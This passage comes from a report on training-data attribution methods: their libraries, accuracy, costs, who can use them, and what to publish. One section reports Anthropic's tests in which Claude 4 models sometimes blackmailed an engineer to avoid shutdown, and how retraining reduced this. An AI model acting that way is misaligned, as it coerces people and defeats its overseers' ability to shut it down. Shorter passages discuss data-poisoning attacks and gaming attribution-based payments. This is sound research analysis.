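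Goodfire's OLMo 2 study, like its later work on preference data, depended on Ai2's openness. Xiao and Aranguri needed the model from before and after DPO, all 378,000 preference pairs, and a record of which language model wrote each answer. The method is a few subtractions and a dot product, so a competent programmer could rebuild it from the description. For this result, publishing the data probably did more for safety than publishing any attribution tool could have.

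Open tools still helped other studies. Rosser and Lee ran EK-FAC with Kronfluence, and Paulo and colleagues used Bergson, so public software libraries contributed to evidence both for and against influence functions. Both teams also used Olmo models.

### Anthropic's explanation of blackmail

One of Anthropic's best-known safety problems is what it calls agentic misalignment. In fictional test scenarios, for example, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem by changing the training data, retraining models and comparing the results. It did not rank individual documents by influence, although Anthropic has access to its own training data and long experience with influence functions. The Jerusalem Post reported that Anthropic traces such behaviour to internet text and to fiction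 about deceptive, power-seeking AI, but this does not mean that the company identified the documents responsible.

The researchers considered three explanations. Safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, other training might have encouraged it, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with expectations from pre-training. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the blackmail tests the model acted on its own with software tools. Further reinforcement learning made their experimental models better behaved, which is evidence against reinforcement learning being the cause.

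Developers can learn a good deal from the experiments about how to repair misbehaviour. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the AI resisted a similar temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advises a user facing a dilemma, worked equally well. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

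These results are weaker evidence about what originally caused the blackmail. If good stories reduce it, bad stories may have encouraged it, but the good ones could equally be offsetting some other influence. Grosse and colleagues found in 2023 that AI-risk articles influenced role-played answers. This finding is consistent with the newer explanation, but by their own account it is weak evidence.

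Attribution would have been poorly suited to finding the gap itself, because an influence function ranks only the examples that are in a data set. At most, it could have shown that the blackmail came mainly from pre-training text. A researcher would still have had to work out what was missing from the safety training.

Google DeepMind also used retraining to look for the origin of Gemini's safety properties. It applied supervised fine-tuning to a model that had only been pre-trained, and found that these two stages together seemed to account for most of the properties and reinforcement learning for few of them. Experiments like this compare whole stages or data sets, so they cannot identify the individual document responsible for a behaviour, but they measure real changes in behaviour and avoid the approximations in an influence score. They require the developer's own data and training system,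 so outsiders who doubt Anthropic's account of the blackmail can't repeat its experiments.

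## What another release adds to the open libraries

Publishing another attribution method changes little if people can already download something as good. By September 2026, researchers had described at least five libraries for training-data attribution, and the newest could score examples for a model with 110 billion parameters. But nobody has shown that any of them gives accurate scores for a whole pre-training run. A method that gave accurate scores at that scale would change much more than a faster version of an existing method.

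### The public libraries

Kronfluence runs EK-FAC, the curvature approximation from Anthropic's 2023 study. It can divide a model among several chips, but it doesn't save training gradients, so it must recompute them for each new set of queries. LogIX, by Sang Keun Choe and colleagues, compresses the gradients and saves them for reuse, but it keeps a complete copy of the model on every chip, so it can't handle models too large for one chip. Juhan Bae and Roger Grosse worked on both the LogIX paper and Anthropic's study, so expertise can reach public tools even when a company doesn't release its code.

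The 2024 library dattri offers many methods, including Shapley values and TRAK, and standard tests for comparing them. The largest model in those tests is GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

Quirke and colleagues presented EleutherAI's Bergson in June 2026. It is available under the permissive MIT licence and includes the first public versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. Developers can use it to save gradients during training, which adds about 17 per cent to the running time, and search them later. Bergson can also score individual tokens, trace behaviour that only a judge can recognise, and retrain small models to measure a method's linear datamodeling score (LDS).

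Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Illinois, followed with dattri-LLM in September 2026. They give a GitHub address for the code but say the official release will come once the paper is accepted.

The table below shows the largest model each library handled, in billions of parameters. Quirke and colleagues tested dattri, Kronfluence and Bergson on eight NVIDIA A100 chips. Liu and colleagues tested LogIX and dattri-LLM on four newer H200 chips, using compressed gradients.

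| Library | Plain gradient comparison | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| dattri | 1.5 | 0.77 |
| Kronfluence | 32 | 14 |
| LogIX | 32 | 32 |
| Bergson | 72 | 14 |
| dattri-LLM | 110 | 110 |

These limits depend on the hardware and settings as well as the software. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Bergson also ran the plain comparison at 110 billion parameters, but it ran out of memory for EK-FAC above 7 billion. Both teams were comparing their own library with competing ones.

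The open libraries are limited by model design as well as size. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parts. Neither Bergson nor Kronfluence can trace the experts in the newest layouts of these models. The dattri library can, but only for small models, so a library that could do this for large models would give outsiders something new.

### Accuracy and scale

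MAGIC, Bergson's most accurate method, is also the hardest to use on a large model. Quirke and colleagues tested four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and MAGIC was far more accurate than the other three.

| Method | LDS | What the method uses |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | Every step of the training run |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | A few checkpoints |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | The final model, with full gradients |
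| TrackStar | 0.184 | The final model, with compressed gradients |

MAGIC's lead comes partly from predicting how one particular training run responds when examples are removed. Earlier methods estimate an average over many possible runs, which can differ from how a single run responds. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fixed the model's starting point and the order of its data, so that only removing examples could change the result. When they removed random selections of one per cent of the fine-tuning data for Gemma 2B, a model with two billion parameters, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

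This accuracy takes a lot of computation because MAGIC works backwards through the whole training run for every query, whereas one TrackStar gradient store can serve thousands of queries. MAGIC also needs more memory. Liu and colleagues ran it on one NVIDIA B200 chip with 183 gigabytes of memory, which was enough for GPT-2 but not for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Quirke and colleagues had run it on a model with seven billion parameters by training a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, instead of all the model's weights.

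Liu and colleagues tested accuracy differently. They trained each model for 16 steps on 512 short passages, then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out one passage each time. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss, followed by the time taken to score 64 queries.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.833 (1,265 s) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
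| SOURCE | 0.773 (846 s) | 0.275 (28,026 s) | Out of disk space |
| AdamW-influence, sampled | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |
| EK-FAC | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |
| TrackStar | 0.523 (34 s) | 0.332 (289 s) | 0.374 (368 s) |

AdamW-influence, which Deng and colleagues introduced in May 2026, follows the whole training run, as MAGIC does. Its sampled version tracks 8,192 randomly chosen entries of each layer's gradient and averages the scores from ten such samples. On GPT-2 it came close to MAGIC's accuracy in a forty-fifth of the time, and it was the most accurate method on both larger models. It appeared about a year after MAGIC and made the trade-off between accuracy and scale much less severe, at least for very short runs.

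Longer training runs are harder to trace because prediction errors build up with every step and grow with the learning rate. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation between predicted and actual effects fell from 0.665 to 0.276 as the learning rate rose twelvefold. Pre-training usually combines higher learning rates with far more steps.

The methods differ less when researchers use them to delete data. In an October 2026 update to Bergson, Quirke and colleagues deleted the one per cent of the data that each method ranked highest for a query, then retrained GPT-2. They measured how much more the loss on the query rose than after a random deletion. The extra rise was 0.100 for MAGIC, 0.070 for EK-FAC, 0.062 for BM25 keyword search and 0.045 for a version of TrackStar. MAGIC's figure is nearly a quarter of the 0.434 by which fine-tuning had lowered the loss on held-out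 text.

A large improvement in LDS can also make little difference to the effect of deleting data. ASTRA, a 2025 refinement of how influence functions handle the inverse Hessian, raised EK-FAC's LDS from 0.454 to 0.685 in the same tests. The extra loss after deletion rose only from 0.070 to 0.077, a difference within the margin of error. Anyone judging how much a new method adds to the public tools should therefore check the results of acting on its rankings as well as its LDS.

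### Large models, few documents

Part of dattri-LLM's speed comes from choosing between two exact ways of representing a gradient. Within one layer, a passage's gradient is a sum with one term per token. Each term is the product of two lists of numbers, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full gradient has about 16.8 million entries. The lists for a 512-token passage have 512 × 8,192 entries, or about 4.2 million, and the library can compare two passages using the lists alone. For a 4,096-token passage, the lists are twice the size of the full gradient. The library estimates how much computation each form needs for each layer and operation, and uses the one that needs less.

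Liu and colleagues report that dattri-LLM processed, on average, 3.2 times as many training sequences per second as the fastest competing library. For plain gradient comparison on the largest model, it was only 1.4 times as fast as Bergson. Its clearest advance was running EK-FAC on models with 72 billion and 110 billion parameters, which no competing library did successfully in these tests.

Each run scored only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, about 262,000 tokens in all. C4, the corpus Google searched with TrackStar, is about 610,000 times larger. The benchmark shows that four chips have enough memory to compute attribution scores for a very large model, but not that anyone could afford to search the model's pre-training data.

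Liu and colleagues did not test accuracy on any model above seven billion parameters. To run EK-FAC on the largest models, they compressed each layer's gradient to a grid of 64 by 64 numbers. On OLMo 3 7B, this compression cut the scoring time from 3,444 seconds to 126 but also lowered the correlation from 0.402 to 0.303.

To demonstrate dattri-LLM's online data selection, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on general instructions to make it better at summarising conversations. At each step, the library dropped the half of the batch that seemed least useful for summaries. The model's perplexity on summaries ended at 5.11, compared with 6.31 when it trained on everything, but each step took 146 milliseconds instead of 89. Pingbang Hu and colleagues had already published the selection method, and their implementation took 154 milliseconds per step, so dattri-LLM made something developers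 could already do more convenient and slightly faster.

### From paper to public code

Bergson's release dates give one measure of how long the public waits for code when researchers publish only a paper. The June 2026 paper on Bergson is a misleading end date for that wait, because much of the code was public earlier. EleutherAI's *Tracing the memory of neural nets with data attribution*, the page for Bergson's first package, shows that TrackStar was already the package's main method in September 2025. In the project's announcements, Quirke and colleagues date support for MAGIC to March 2026. The announcements end that month and do not mention SOURCE, which appears in the June paper.

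| Method | Paper | First public code | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | October 2024 | By September 2025 | At most 11 months |
| MAGIC | April 2025 | March 2026 | 11 months |
| SOURCE | May 2024 | Between March and June 2026 | About two years |

On one reading, keeping code private delays other people by one or two years, which is a long time in AI. Quirke and colleagues give this some support by describing the engineering needed to run attribution at scale as significant. Someone worried about capability spillover could therefore publish the equations, keep the code private, and expect to slow down at least some of the developers who would use it.

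Alternatively, the papers may have been enough, and the lag may show only how long it took for someone to want public code and write it. EleutherAI, a small non-profit team, created the Bergson repository in May 2025 and had a working version of TrackStar within about four months. Ilyas and Engstrom had left out the batch size for their GPT-2 experiment, so Quirke and colleagues had to choose their own, but they still obtained scores comparable to the published ones for MAGIC, SOURCE and EK-FAC.

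The second reading fits large AI companies better. They have more engineers than EleutherAI and don't need to publish what they build, so the public lag is only an upper limit on how long a private copy would take. The first reading is more accurate for academics who depend on other people's software. Keeping code private may therefore slow university safety researchers more than the companies that want stronger models.

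It is also unclear whether anyone withheld code on purpose. Academic teams often publish without code because tidying it up takes time and earns little credit. A lag caused by lack of effort doesn't show how well deliberate secrecy would work, since a team that wanted to keep a method private would also leave details out of the paper.

People reuse the methods once they are public. *GUILD* (2026) applies MAGIC to demonstrations that teach robots by imitation, and estimates how giving each demonstration more or less weight would affect the robot's performance. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) uses it to study how a model acquires a capability during training. Both papers appeared in November 2026, eight months after Bergson added MAGIC, but the timing is only weak evidence that a lack of code had been the obstacle. *GUILD* credits the algorithm in an earlier paper by Engstrom and colleagues, and its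 team may have written its own code.

### Rebuilding methods with AI

AI programming tools should shorten these lags. Liu and colleagues disclose that they used generative AI to implement methods for dattri-LLM and reviewed the results for correctness. They don't say how much of the code it wrote or how much time it saved. Their experience is evidence that AI already helps experts build attribution software, but not that an AI agent could rebuild a method from a paper without expert help.

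Attribution is a promising task for such agents because they can check their work on a small model. If the published method has an LDS of 0.98 on GPT-2 and the agent's version scores 0.3, something is wrong, and the agent can try again. Bergson already includes a command that runs this test. EleutherAI has also published *bergson-smollm2-lds-8k*, which contains a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on 8,000 passages and 100 other versions, each retrained without a random one per cent of those passages. Anyone testing an attribution method on this data can skip the retraining.

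Small tests don't catch every mistake, however. TRAK looked good with a few hundred candidates for each fact but failed almost completely with millions. An agent could reproduce a method's results on GPT-2 and still get the scaling wrong, and detecting the error takes computing power that an outsider may not have.

If agents do become good at implementing methods from papers, withholding code will achieve less and the decision to publish the paper will matter more. Safety researchers without engineering support would benefit, because they would no longer have to wait for a group like EleutherAI to build a public version.

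### Which gaps remain

The public tools already allow fairly ambitious studies. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used Bergson's version of TrackStar to study which parts of Dolma 3, the pre-training corpus for OLMo 3, affect a model's social reasoning. They sorted the corpus into groups and added up the influence scores within each one. To check the results, they made the model unlearn selected groups and compared the effect with unlearning random documents on the same topics. They published the code and the scores for individual documents on the project's website, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara*. The files include records of how they sampled the corpus, so the scores probably do not cover every document.

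Another version of TrackStar would add little for a team like this, even if it ran three times as fast. The team could score more documents for the same money, but it could already do the study. Publishing or withholding it would have a small effect on safety and capabilities.

A release can also remove one obstacle and leave the others in place. MAGIC, for instance, needs 1,000 passes back through training for 1,000 queries. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce that number by measuring combinations of queries. If the influence patterns of all 1,000 queries are close to mixtures of the same 50 patterns, 50 well-chosen passes can recover most of the information. Each of these passes needs an extra forward pass to work out how much of every pattern belongs to each query. Chen and colleagues propose two ways of choosing the combinations.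 One aims to recover the scores themselves, which gives more weight to queries with large effects, while the other aims for a high LDS and treats all queries equally.

The savings would help anyone who wants to trace many behaviours in one model, including safety teams investigating failures and developers studying benchmark results. But Chen and colleagues tested their methods only on a small image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, and every pass still has to go back through the whole training run. Their work makes accurate attribution more practical for small models but does not extend it to large ones.

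The most important gap is accurate attribution over a whole pre-training run, and software alone may not close it. MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning small changes to the data have steady effects. If giving a document one per cent more weight lowers the loss by 0.01, giving it two per cent more should lower it by about 0.02. In a run that isn't smooth, the second change might raise the loss instead. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, many standard ways of training are not smooth, and no method that simply adds up the contributions of examples can predict their results well. Quirke and colleagues warn in the Bergson documentation that smoothness is low in the early steps of pre-training.

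A developer can often replace a training procedure with a similar one that is smooth, but an outsider who downloads a finished model cannot, because it has already been trained. A breakthrough here might therefore be a new way to train models, which would help the companies that train them long before it helped anyone else.

### Evidence of a real advance

To show that a method had closed this gap, a team would have to test it on pre-training, not fine-tuning. The test could be fairly small:

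1. Train a model with about a billion parameters from scratch on tens of billions of tokens.
2. Use the method to choose one per cent of the data for a target behaviour, and predict how much the behaviour will change without it.
3. Train again without that data, and again after deleting the same amount chosen by keyword search and at random.
4. Repeat every run with different starting points, to separate the effect of the data from chance.

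Three repeats of each of the four kinds of run would make 12 training runs, far fewer than the 400 behind Bergson's table. The new method would need to beat keyword search by a clear margin and predict the size of the change as well as its direction. Existing results for pre-training don't meet this standard. Chang and colleagues considered retraining impractical for full-scale pre-training and relied on their one-step test instead.

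Testing a method on one model size and one task would not be enough. In tests by Liu and colleagues, every method produced lower correlations for the 1.5-billion-parameter model than for GPT-2, and a method that works at a billion parameters may fail at a hundred billion. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark that covers data selection, filtering of toxic or biased text, and tracing of facts, found that no attribution method was best at all three. Simpler methods were sometimes competitive, and the results depended on the design of each test.

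Some indirect checks need no retraining. Bergson can estimate how smooth a run is before anyone relies on its scores. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that estimates the error in each example's score, and these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors. They tested the formula only on small image classifiers. If it also worked for language models, a team could use it to argue that its scores for a large run were reliable without repeating the run, although actually deleting data and retraining a few times would be more persuasive.

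Anyone who claims that a release removes a bottleneck should also name a job that people could not do before. For example, a team might show that tracing a behaviour through a full pre-training corpus would take a university group ten years with Bergson and one month with the new method. Cutting a job from two weeks to four days would save money, but the group could have done it anyway. The comparison has to use the best public tool on the day of the decision, because a method that would have been a breakthrough in 2024 may have several free equivalents by 2026.

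## Who can use attribution at scale

A better public tool helps only people who have something to run it on. To trace a language model's behaviour and act on the result, a user needs four things:

1. The training data, because attribution can rank only the examples the user has.
2. The model's weights, along with checkpoints for unrolled differentiation.
3. Enough computing power and storage to calculate a gradient for each example and keep it.
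4. The ability to retrain, both to repair the model and to find out whether the scores were right.

People who can rank a model's training documents by their influence on a behaviour, but can't retrain the model, might recommend an obvious fix such as removing the highest-ranked documents and may never learn that it fails. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Coalson and colleagues on toxic output, which used influence functions to rank a small model's training documents. Removing the top tenth reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model's perplexity 21 per cent worse. Suppressing individual tokens during training cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level.

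### What a search costs

Computing power separates users sharply, because the cost grows with the number of examples. In 2024 Cheng and colleagues estimated what it would take to search all the pre-training data of a leading model. They assumed 60 billion training sequences, with each gradient compressed to 16,384 numbers:

60 billion × 16,384 ≈ 983 trillion numbers.

At one byte per number, the gradient store would fill about one petabyte, or a million gigabytes. Calculating the gradients would take roughly as much computation as one training pass through the data. Developers train large models for only a few passes, so this could be a large fraction of the computation used in the original training run.

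Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller. Goodfire searched about 378,000 preference pairs in its study of OLMo 2. With the same compression and two bytes per number, their gradients would take 378,000 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, or about 12 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A developer with so few examples could also compress the gradients less. Cheng and colleagues suggest keeping about 64,000 numbers per example, which would take about 50 gigabytes and should make the scores more accurate.

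*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) reports storage and processing time for the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. One uncompressed gradient takes 62.4 gigabytes, so storing gradients for even the preference pairs would take about 24 petabytes. The paper's method, EOGP, reduces the gradient for each of the model's weight matrices to about 2,000 numbers, then keeps only their signs and average size. If the numbers are 3, −1 and −2, it stores +, −, − and the average size, 2. For a query of (1, 0, −1), the true dot product is 5, and the estimate from the stored signs is 2 × (1 + 0 + 1) = 4. Each sign takes one bit, so the compressed gradient for a whole example takes 115.6 kilobytes. Processing each example took 0.247 seconds on one NVIDIA B200 chip.

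The table applies these figures to both collections, assuming that every example takes as long as those in the test.

| | 378,000 preference pairs | 60 billion pre-training sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 numbers each, one byte per number | 6 gigabytes | 1 petabyte |
| 16,384 numbers each, two bytes per number | 12 gigabytes | 2 petabytes |
| EOGP store | 44 gigabytes | 6.9 petabytes |
| EOGP processing time on one chip | 26 hours | 470 years |

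With 10,000 chips, the 470-year computation would take 17 days. The preference pairs might take two days on one chip instead of 26 hours, since each pair contains two answers. EOGP also needs about 480 gigabytes of shared files for this model, however few examples are used, so a small study needs a large disk but not a data centre.

An academic team has already done this for a larger model. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) searched the fine-tuning data of Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They compressed each layer's gradient to a grid of numbers and approximated the grid as the product of two short lists. For a 32-by-32 grid, this means storing 64 numbers instead of 1,024. Processing 3.8 million examples took 186 to 200 hours on two NVIDIA H200 chips, and the stored data took up about 360 to 1,430 gigabytes. At a rental price of $4 per chip-hour, the longer run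 would cost $1,600. At the same rate, 60 billion sequences would cost about $25 million.

Searching a sample of the pre-training data takes much less compute than searching all of it. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least ten million passages for Anthropic's 2023 study. At EOGP's speed, a university with eight B200 chips could process ten million passages for a 32-billion-parameter model in under four days. But a sample may miss the documents that influenced the behaviour being traced.

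Storage is easier to reduce than computation. Bergson, the library by Quirke and colleagues, can discard each gradient after using it and keep only each example's score on questions chosen in advance. One four-byte score for each of 60 billion sequences would take 240 gigabytes instead of a petabyte. But every new set of questions then requires another pass through the data.

Large developers are better placed to run attribution over a whole pre-training corpus, but almost anyone who can fine-tune a model also has the resources to trace its behaviour to the fine-tuning data.

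### The 2024 forecast

Inaccurate scores are of little use, even if they are affordable. In mid-2024, Cheng and colleagues expected efficient, accurate attribution on frontier models to take at least two years, and possibly four or five. Researchers would first need a year or two to show that attribution stayed accurate with compressed gradients and to develop tests that could prove it. A leading laboratory would then need at least another year, and perhaps two or three, to make the methods work on its own models. This puts the forecast between mid-2026 and mid-2029.

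The first stage has gone roughly as they expected, at least on small models. In tests on GPT-2, Heo and colleagues came close to the LDS of one uncompressed influence function while using over 400 times less storage. But uncompressed influence functions are only moderately accurate. In GPT-2 tests by Li and colleagues, EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.39 and took 20 hours to answer a batch of 487 queries. LoRIF scored 0.34 in under five minutes with a 511-gibibyte store, and 0.14 in three seconds with a 4-gibibyte store.

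Neither team retrained its larger models. Heo and colleagues checked how closely EOGP's rankings agreed with EK-FAC's. On GPT-2, versions of the methods that agreed more closely with EK-FAC tended to have a higher LDS, so agreement is a reasonable substitute when retraining would take too much compute. But agreement can't show whether EK-FAC itself is still accurate at 32 billion parameters.

Progress on pre-training data has been slower. Chang and colleagues searched a whole corpus for an eight-billion-parameter model within months of the forecast, but could not afford to check the results by retraining. *STRIDE* (2026) provides a stronger test on smaller models. It measures LDS at four model sizes, using 256 subsets of the pre-training data at each size. The largest model has 1.38 billion parameters and was trained on 18.2 billion tokens. The paper's new method beat the earlier ones and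 took 9.9 hours on the largest model. One earlier method took 24 hours and had an LDS of only 0.07.

By December 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated accurate attribution over the pre-training data of a frontier model. The forecast's earliest date has passed, but its latest is more than two years away, so it is too soon to call it wrong. Cheng and colleagues also expected the last stage to happen almost entirely inside a leading laboratory, which might not announce it. They were right that attribution would become practical for fine-tuning data first.

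### What each kind of user has

The table compares seven kinds of user. Some entries, especially those for data-curation firms and malicious users, are inferences from how these users normally work.

| User | Training data | Weights or checkpoints | Computing power | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | All of its own | Both | Enough for pre-training data | Yes, though full runs are expensive |
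| Developer of open-weight models | All of its own | Both | Often enough for pre-training data | Yes |
| Data-curation firm | Its own collection, but rarely all of a client's data | Public weights, unless a client shares its own | Usually enough for fine-tuning data | Small test models |
| Academic or non-profit group | Only that of fully open models | Both, for fully open models | Enough for fine-tuning data or a sample of pre-training data | Small models and fine-tuning |
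| Outside auditor | What the developer shares | What the developer shares | Often the developer's | Only with the developer's help |
| Company that fine-tunes open models | Its own fine-tuning data | Both, for its own fine-tuning | Enough for its own data | Yes |
| Malicious user | Public data and their own | Public weights | Varies | Only their own copy of a model |

Developers of open-weight models, such as the companies behind Llama and Qwen, are in nearly the same position as frontier laboratories because they have the data they trained on. People who download those models do not have that data.

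Among outsiders, companies that fine-tune an open model are the best placed to use attribution. They chose the data, can save checkpoints, and can repeat the training in hours or days. If they train a small adapter instead of all the model's weights, the gradients shrink by orders of magnitude, according to Quirke and colleagues. Public libraries such as dattri-LLM, by Liu and colleagues, can handle larger models than most companies would fine-tune. A company that fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's online service can't calculate gradients because it never receives the weights. It could calculate scores on an open model instead, but Paulo and colleagues found that one model's scores are often a poor guide to another's.

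A company that has all four things still may not use attribution. In 2023 Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners for *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*. Six built machine-learning models and four used them, mostly in health care and recruitment. None used attribution. The developers thought data mattered most to a model's performance, but relied mainly on their own experience to choose it. They used other tools for explaining models only when these worked without extra setup. One doubted that finding a single influential example in a large data set would be informative, and preferred results for whole collections. The study was small and came before libraries such as Bergson, but it suggests that easy-to-use software could attract more new users than a faster algorithm would.

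Academic groups can often calculate attribution scores but lack the resources to check them. Li and colleagues didn't have the resources to train models like Apertus-70B and OLMo 3 7B, so they used the published versions and judged their results with a version of Google's one-step test. Their tests on GPT-2 support this shortcut, since methods that did well on the one-step test generally had a higher LDS too.

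A firm that prepares training data for other companies has candidate documents but may never have access to a client's model. It could score the documents with an open model and train small models to test its selection. The client would still have to check whether the benefit carried over to its own, larger model.

Auditors depend on the developer for almost everything they need to use attribution. Cheng and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to let auditors run attribution queries. OpenAI's embedded assessors already have some access to training data by agreement. An auditor who finds a suspicious group of documents still needs the developer to retrain the model without them to test whether they caused the behaviour. Otherwise, the auditor has to report an untested explanation.

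### Private data and public tools

A laboratory can download a public attribution library, run it on private data and keep the results private. Outsiders can't use the library to study the laboratory's model without that data. Attribution requires openness about training data, which commercial services don't provide, as Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*. Several non-profit projects publish all their data, so outside research is concentrated on their models.

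Public weights alone aren't enough to trace a model's behaviour to its training data. Someone who downloads Llama could score passages from a public collection of web text, but wouldn't know which of them Meta had used. A high score for a passage the model never saw can suggest what further training on it would do, but can't explain how the model came to behave as it does.

Cheng and colleagues doubted that governments would force laboratories to publish their data. They expected the United States to avoid a rule that would help Chinese competitors. They thought the European Union might see more benefit in openness, but that any such rule would meet strong resistance from industry and in the courts.

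Closed laboratories can also learn from public research more easily than outside researchers can learn from theirs. Matlin and colleagues want researchers to turn attribution rankings into general rules describing useful data, which developers could apply to new text without running attribution again. If a university discovered such a rule with an Olmo model, a closed laboratory could apply it to a private corpus the next day, with no obligation to share what it found. So far this is only a proposal with no new experiments, and Matlin and colleagues say their position fails if the rules don't beat simple classifiers given the same total resources, including those used to discover the rules.

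Withholding the tools might do little to limit laboratories, which can use them on more models than anyone else can but could also build them anyway. Anthropic and Google have already developed their own methods. Public code makes more difference to people who lack the engineers to write it. For example, Li and colleagues published LoRIF's code with their paper, first posted in January 2026. By October, *Follow the Gradient* (2026) had adapted LoRIF's compression method to trace a loss of safety back to training data.

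This reply is convincing for the largest developers but less convincing for medium-sized ones. A company with private data and a few thousand chips, but no attribution specialists, may gain as much from public code as a university does, and may use it mainly to raise benchmark scores.

### Poisoning

Matlin and colleagues warn that a map of which data support which abilities could help people poison a model or concentrate harmful skills in it. Kowal and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can concentrate harm when they trained models on only the most influential examples. They controlled the whole data set, but an attacker who wants to damage someone else's model usually controls only a small part of the data and can't see the rest.

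The evidence for that kind of attack is weak so far. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) discusses Infusion, a method that uses influence functions to choose and alter training examples. Infusion changed behaviour reliably only in image tasks, and in language models the effect diminished with longer training. Such attacks may become more effective as attribution becomes more accurate, but defenders would benefit too, since Li and colleagues list diagnosing poisoned data among the uses of attribution. A developer who can search the full data set and retrain has a large advantage over an attacker who can do neither.

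### Private training data

An attribution service can reveal whose records are in the training data. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) examined systems that explain a prediction by showing the training records that most influenced it. When the system showed the top five, on average a quarter of the training records in each data set appeared in the explanations of their own predictions, which confirmed that the model had trained on them. The share was two-thirds in a set of hospital records, where a record's presence could reveal that someone had been a patient. For the least exposed data set, showing only the most influential record still revealed 10 per cent of the training records.

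These experiments predate large language models, and the rates may be quite different for passages of web text. The leak came from showing private records in answer to queries, so publishing an attribution method's code would not cause it unless someone also offered a service based on private data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, notes that another approach, which measures a record's influence on itself, requires privileged information about the model and its training. Most outsiders don't have that information.

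### Payments based on attribution

Some researchers and companies want to use attribution to pay writers and artists whose work an AI system draws on. A simple rule is to divide the payment for each output equally among the 1,000 training passages with the highest attribution scores. If writers own 720 of those passages, they receive 72 cents of every dollar. But once scores determine payments, both the people who supply data and the companies that use it have a reason to influence the scores.

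In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a dishonest data supplier could inflate its share of the credit. In image classification and text generation, small changes to the supplier's data raised its share to between 185 and 643 per cent of its original level. The method that reached 643 per cent used only the model's predictions and no attribution scores.

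A developer can push payments down. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, trained a small language model on 20 books and treated 15 of them as works whose authors were owed money. They then gave the model a common kind of further training, without altering the authors' data or breaking the payment rules. In the most severe test, the authors' share fell from 72 to 26 cents per dollar when payments were based on TRAK. With another method, LoGra, it fell only to 60 cents. One author lost 89 per cent under TRAK.

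Keating and colleagues argue that the developer in this test kept the value of the books while paying less for them, but their evidence is mixed. A language model acting as a judge matched the model's output to the right book 82 per cent of the time after the extra training, up from 67 per cent before. But the model's accuracy at predicting the next token in unseen passages from the authors' books fell from 68 to 48 per cent. A milder version of the training lowered accuracy only to 61 per cent, but reduced the authors' share under TRAK by just 9 per cent. A developer might not accept such a loss of quality to save on payments, and nobody has shown how large the trade-off would be for a commercial model.

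Keating and colleagues did not need to know which attribution method would set the payments, so keeping the method secret would not have protected the writers. Secrecy would also have made it harder for the writers to check their payments. Wührl and colleagues note that blanket licences could meet some financial claims without detailed attribution. Writers who want public credit for their work would still need detailed attribution.

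## Which methods, code and results to publish

An attribution project can produce a paper, a software library, a set of scores and a retrained model, and its team can decide separately whether to release each. Quirke and colleagues, for example, published the Bergson library but withheld the products of their biosecurity experiment. The judgments below about particular kinds of release are inferences, mostly from arguments about interpretability in general.

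### Bergson's biosecurity experiment

Quirke and colleagues wanted to find the individual tokens that teach a model hazardous biology. They started with Deep Ignorance 7B, a model whose developers had filtered such material out of its training data, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly from texts related to biological hazards. They then used MAGIC to trace its performance on a multiple-choice biosecurity test to individual tokens.

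To check the scores, Quirke and colleagues retrained the model without the most influential 10 per cent of tokens, and again without a random 10 per cent. The test loss rose by 0.062 after the targeted filtering and by 0.003 after the random filtering. If the loss is the usual one, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, a probability of 50 per cent would fall to about 47 per cent after the targeted filtering and barely change after the random filtering. Attribution had clearly found tokens that mattered more than most. But they don't report how much fine-tuning had lowered the loss, so it's unclear what share of the knowledge the filtering removed.

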